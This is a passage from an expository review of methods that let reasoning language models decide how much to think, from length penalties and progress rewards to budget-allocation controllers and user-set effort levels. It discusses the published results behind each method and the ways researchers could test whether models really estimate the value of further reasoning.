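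The length penalty may explain why the cut was uniform. The larger model's chains averaged 146 tokens, for a total penalty of 14.6, which a chain could offset only by making the correct answer two million times more probable. Taken literally, this means almost every chain has a negative reward. Training still works because it compares chains with one another. But it compares them with answering immediately only if the model happens to write an empty chain, so it teaches the model to prefer its shorter chains more than it teaches it when to think.

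### Rewarding progress

In *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025) made the comparison with stopping part of training. They treated each question as a task in meta-reinforcement learning and divided the model's reasoning into episodes, such as separate attempts or checks. The model learns about the question from its earlier episodes, as the network in RL² learned about slot machines from its earlier plays. The RL² network received a reward after every play, but a reasoning model usually receives one only for its final answer.

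Let $J_j$ be the chance that the model would answer correctly if it had to stop after episode $j$, and $J^*_j$ the same chance for the best model that training could produce. Over $k$ episodes, the **cumulative regret** is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=0}^{k-1}\big(J^*_j-J_j\big)\Big].$$

Suppose one solution's chance of success is 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent after each of its four episodes. Another's stays at 30 percent for three episodes, then jumps to 90. If the best model would be at 90 percent throughout, the regrets are 1.2 and 1.8. Training only on final answers treats the two solutions equally, although the second would usually fail if its tokens ran out after the third episode.

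Nobody knows $J^*_j$, so **meta reinforcement fine-tuning** adds a bonus for progress, equal to $J_j-J_{j-1}$. The training program measures this progress, which is the benefit of a computation, by trial instead of calculating it. It interrupts the reasoning after a random number of episodes, then makes the model answer immediately in half of the continuations and lets it reason further in the other half. Further reasoning earns no bonus if it doesn't produce more correct answers.

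Qu and colleagues used similar interruptions to show that the problem occurs in practice. They gave competition mathematics problems to a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 and interrupted its reasoning at words such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", which divided it into episodes. In solutions with 6 to 10 episodes, each episode improved the chance of success. In solutions with 41 to 45, accuracy did not rise steadily and sometimes fell. Stopping earlier and taking a majority vote among several quick answers worked better, so the model already had useful information that its further reasoning failed to use.

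They then trained two models of 1.5 billion parameters. Averaged over five mathematics tests, the progress bonus raised the two models' accuracy by 1.4 and 2.2 points, compared with 0.5 and 1.1 for rewarding final answers alone. Models trained with the bonus also needed about a third fewer tokens for the same performance. The gains are modest, but both models had already learned from similar training or from a model that had. On the one model where they tried it, a simple length penalty lowered average accuracy by 3.7 points. This penalty discourages every token equally, including those that a hard problem needs.

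### Do models ration their thinking?

Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, gave seven reasoning models an exam of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions, with one token budget to spread across the whole exam. The models were two small versions of DeepSeek-R1, three Qwen3 models and two preview versions of DeepSeek-V4. Each model received every question and its point value at the start, and could answer in any order or skip questions.

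The models mostly worked through the questions in the order they appeared. The table gives average correlations between the tokens spent on a question and three of its features.

| Questions in the exam | Later position | Greater difficulty | More points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.17 | +0.33 | 0.00 |
| 10 | −0.38 | +0.26 | +0.04 |
| 20 | −0.48 | +0.11 | +0.11 |

The models used more of their budget on hard questions, but less so as the budget shrank. Fan and colleagues interpret this as models continuing once they are into a hard question, not deciding beforehand that it deserves more effort. When given 20 questions, the five smaller models did substantial work on only 40 percent of them, and the DeepSeek-V4 models on 23 and 29 percent.

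To test whether the models chose the right questions, Fan and colleagues let each model try every question alone with up to 40,960 tokens. This let them rank questions by points per token, a sensible way to fill a limited budget. In one set of ten-question exams, the models chose the best questions no more often than chance, and they used 32 percent of their tokens on questions they had got wrong even with the large budget. Putting the hardest questions first, when these were also worth the fewest points, lowered the two DeepSeek-V4 models' scores by 16 to 19 points. With 20 questions, giving every question an equal share of the budget would have raised all seven models' scores, by 5 points on average.

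Telling the models to plan helped them reach more questions but not choose better ones. In 20-question exams, the share of questions that the five smaller models reached rose from 40 to 54 percent, but they still followed the order on the page almost as closely as before. The models showed the same habits when predicting the output of short computer programs.

Ordinary training may never have required the skill that the exam tests. A model that practises one question at a time can learn a fixed threshold for how much benefit justifies another token, but in an exam that threshold should be higher when more questions remain. Fan and colleagues mention a newer method, ROI-Reasoning, that trains models to solve or skip questions under a shared token limit, though only in a fixed order. Fan and colleagues did not test the strongest commercial models.

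In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) studied how the length of reasoning on each question affects accuracy. They had two 32-billion-parameter models, DeepSeek-R1-32B and s1-32B, reason for set lengths from 500 to 16,000 tokens. They cut the reasoning off at the limit and added the word "Wait" if a model began to finish early. On 60 problems from AIME, a competition for strong school students, R1's accuracy rose from 28.2 percent at 500 tokens to 53.8 percent at 8,000 and 55.8 percent at 12,000, then fell to 54.9 percent at 16,000.

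This is good evidence that extra thinking has diminishing returns, but not that it does harm. The final drop of 0.9 points is about half a problem, and one run on 60 problems can't produce a change that small. The paper's counts of changed answers are also hard to believe. From 1,000 tokens onwards, it reports 142 changes from wrong to right and 31 from right to wrong, a difference of 111. Each problem can add at most one to that difference, so with 60 problems it can't exceed 60.

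Accuracy fell further on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, from 55.6 percent at 10,000 tokens to 53.1 percent at 16,000. Zhou and colleagues also found that answers that ran long without forcing were less often correct, but models tend to write more on harder questions, so this doesn't show that length caused the errors. Qu and colleagues provide better evidence of harm in their R1 results because they tracked accuracy within the same solutions.

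The finding about difficulty matters more for deciding how many tokens to give each problem. On MATH-500, a set of competition math problems rated by difficulty, accuracy peaked at about 1,000 tokens for the easiest problems and 7,500 for the hardest. Even if extra tokens never hurt, using 7,500 on every problem would waste most of the tokens spent on the easiest ones.

### Forecasts, controllers and shadow prices

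One remedy is to have the model forecast how its own work will turn out. Manvi, Hong and colleagues (2025) introduce a version of this called **ZIP-RC** in *Zero-Overhead Introspection for Adaptive Test-Time Compute*. A language model's output layer has spare positions for tokens the model never writes. They train these positions to give a probability for every combination of final score and remaining length, so each new token comes with a forecast that takes no extra computation.

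A separate program uses the forecasts to decide which drafts of an answer to continue, drop or start. If $A$ is a set of drafts, $Z(s)$ the final score of draft $s$ and $L(s)$ its remaining length, the program looks for the set with the highest value of

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{s\in A}Z(s)\Big]-\beta\Big(\alpha\sum_{s\in A}\mathbb{E}[L(s)]+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{s\in A}L(s)\Big]\Big).$$

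The penalty $\beta$ applies to a mixture of total computation and waiting time, with $\alpha$ setting the balance. If each draft has an independent 60 percent chance of a perfect score and otherwise scores zero, a second draft raises the expected best score from 0.60 to 0.84, and a third raises it to 0.94. If each draft has a 95 percent chance, a second one adds less than 0.05 and is probably not worth the penalty. The program can also plan to abandon drafts that run too long. Its calculation treats the plan as otherwise fixed, which underestimates the value of continuing, but the program repeats the calculation as the drafts grow.

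With the 1.7-billion-parameter model Qwen3-1.7B, ZIP-RC answered 65.8 percent of the AIME 2024 problems correctly, compared with 53.1 percent for a majority vote among three answers using about the same amount of computation. On easy school problems, the gain was only one percentage point. A simpler method, which used the forecasts to drop any draft whose expected score fell below a threshold, reached 43.3 percent on AIME. So most of the advantage came from weighing expected score against length, though 30 AIME problems provide only limited evidence.

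The forecasts become more accurate as the model works through an answer. Manvi and colleagues compared forecasts made at the beginning with the actual results of repeated attempts, and found that about 46 percent of the probability was assigned to the wrong results. Forecasts made at the end were right about whether the answer was correct 88 percent of the time.

**MetaCtrl** (Wen, Han and colleagues, 2026) adds a second, smaller model to supervise a reasoning model without changing it. It pauses the reasoner at the ends of paragraphs. A controller with 4 billion parameters then reads the reasoning so far and chooses one of four actions: let the reasoner continue, ask it to be more concise, ask it to skip unnecessary steps, or tell it to conclude. The controller is trained with reinforcement learning. Correct answers earn more if they are shorter than other correct answers to the same question.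 Wrong answers all earn the same penalty, so the controller gains nothing by cutting a solution short and getting it wrong.

With the controller, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 went from 50.0 to 56.7 percent on AIME 2024, or two more problems out of 30, while using 44 percent fewer tokens. On GPQA Diamond, its accuracy rose from 32.8 to 42.4 percent with 58 percent fewer tokens. The controller also worked on models it was not trained with. It cut the reasoning of a 32-billion-parameter version of R1 by an average of 46 percent across four tests and left accuracy almost unchanged. However, the reward counts only the reasoner's tokens, not the computation the controller uses each time it reads the reasoning. For a 7-billion-parameter reasoner, this overhead could cancel a noticeable part of the saving.

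Neither method divides a limited budget among different questions. Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization*, do, although their budget is a number of separate answers to vote on and not a length of reasoning. They first measure the accuracy on each training question with 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 answers. For each question $x$ they then choose the number $b$ that maximises

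$$\text{Acc}(x,b)-\lambda\,b.$$

The **shadow price** $\lambda$ starts as a guess. The program raises it if the chosen numbers of answers use too much computation on average, and lowers it if they use too little. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.05, and generating four answers instead of one would raise accuracy from 90 to 92 percent on one question and from 40 to 70 percent on another. The three extra answers subtract 0.15 from the net value, which is more than the gain of 0.02 on the first question but less than the gain of 0.30 on the second, so only the second should get them. A question the model cannot solve also gets one answer, because more would not help.

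This calculation needs the true accuracies, which are unavailable for a new question. Zhai and colleagues therefore train a small classifier to predict the best number of answers from the question's wording and a quick measure of the model's uncertainty. With DeepSeek-V3 and an average of about two answers per question, the classifier reached 56.2 percent on 200 competition problems, close to the 57.1 percent possible with known accuracies. Giving every question two answers reached 51.7 percent, but that is a weak baseline because a vote between two answers can't settle a disagreement. With a budget of three answers per question, a random mix of answer counts reached 53.4 percent and the classifier reached 57.5 percent.

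The three methods base their decisions on different information. Zhai and colleagues' classifier decides before the reasoning starts, so it can't adjust if a question turns out to be easier than it looked. MetaCtrl can follow the reasoning, but only through the text, which also allows it to supervise models it wasn't trained with. ZIP-RC can use the model's internal activity, but it has to be trained separately for each model.

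### Effort settings in public models

The leading public models now adjust how much they reason, within a setting that the user controls. Claude Fable 5.2 has five effort levels, from low to max, and uses high by default. Anthropic's *Effort* describes the setting as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget", and adds that max often improves little on the level below. According to Anthropic's *Adaptive thinking*, a model on a low setting skips reasoning for simple tasks, while on high it almost always reasons. Anthropic says users of Fable 5.2 can't turn off its reasoning or set a fixed thinking budget, but they can cap the total length of its output.

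OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists the same five levels, and medium is the default for OpenAI's cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol. The idea has spread quickly. Neowin's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.1 for developers with adaptive reasoning capability* reported it as a main feature of GPT-5.1 in late 2025.

In decision-theoretic terms, the user sets something like a penalty on reasoning, and the model decides how much to reason given that penalty. The user also has to know how much the answer matters, since the model often can't tell from a question whether a mistake would be trivial or serious. These pages describe how to use the settings but not how training produced the behaviour, so they don't show whether the models weigh the benefits of more reasoning against the penalty.

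### Estimates or habits?

A model can vary its reasoning sensibly without estimating the value of further reasoning. It might have learned that competition problems need long answers and trivia questions need short ones. On questions like those in training, this habit could save as many tokens as an estimate would. But it can do worse than an estimate on unfamiliar questions, just as the agent that had learned a Beta(20,20) prior did well only until it was given an option from another family.

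Some of these systems estimate the value of computation because their designers gave them a formula for it. ZIP-RC calculates this value from its forecasts. Zhai and colleagues calculate it from measured accuracies, then train a classifier to imitate the result, but the classifier could be relying on surface features such as a question's length. During training, meta reinforcement fine-tuning measures the benefit of continuing to reason, but the finished model need not represent that benefit. De Sabbata and colleagues' reward depends on the correct answer, so the model can't calculate it on a new question and has to rely on what training has made likely. Their larger model, which shortened everything by the same proportion, looks more like a case of habit.

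Questions a model can't solve offer one way to tell whether it estimates the value of further reasoning or just has a habit of writing more when a question looks harder. Further reasoning is worth little when the model already has the answer, more when the answer is within reach, and little again when the question is beyond it. A model that estimated this value would stop early on questions it couldn't solve, while a model with the habit would write the most on them. Fan and colleagues' models used about a third of their tokens on questions they couldn't solve, which is consistent with the habit.

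Researchers could also keep the question the same and change the reasoning budget or the points at stake. Those same models barely responded to point values, which suggests that they reason out of habit, but they may never have been trained with a budget shared across questions. A fairer test would train a model on short exams and then give it longer ones with different budgets and points. If it still divided its effort well, an estimate of how much more reasoning would help would explain this better than habit. Another test would give the model a useful hint halfway through a problem. A model that makes such estimates should stop sooner, while one that relies only on how the question looks should continue as before.

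Looking inside a model is harder. Even if researchers could read a forecast of future progress from its internal activity, the model might not be using that forecast to decide when to stop reasoning. To find out, they would have to alter the forecast and check whether the model then stopped earlier or later.

The most direct test would use the interruptions from meta reinforcement fine-tuning. Researchers could interrupt a model at many points, measure how much further reasoning would raise its chance of success, and check whether the model tends to stop on its own where that gain is small. They would need to compare questions of similar difficulty and type, because across very different questions, habit alone could lead the model to stop where the gain is small.
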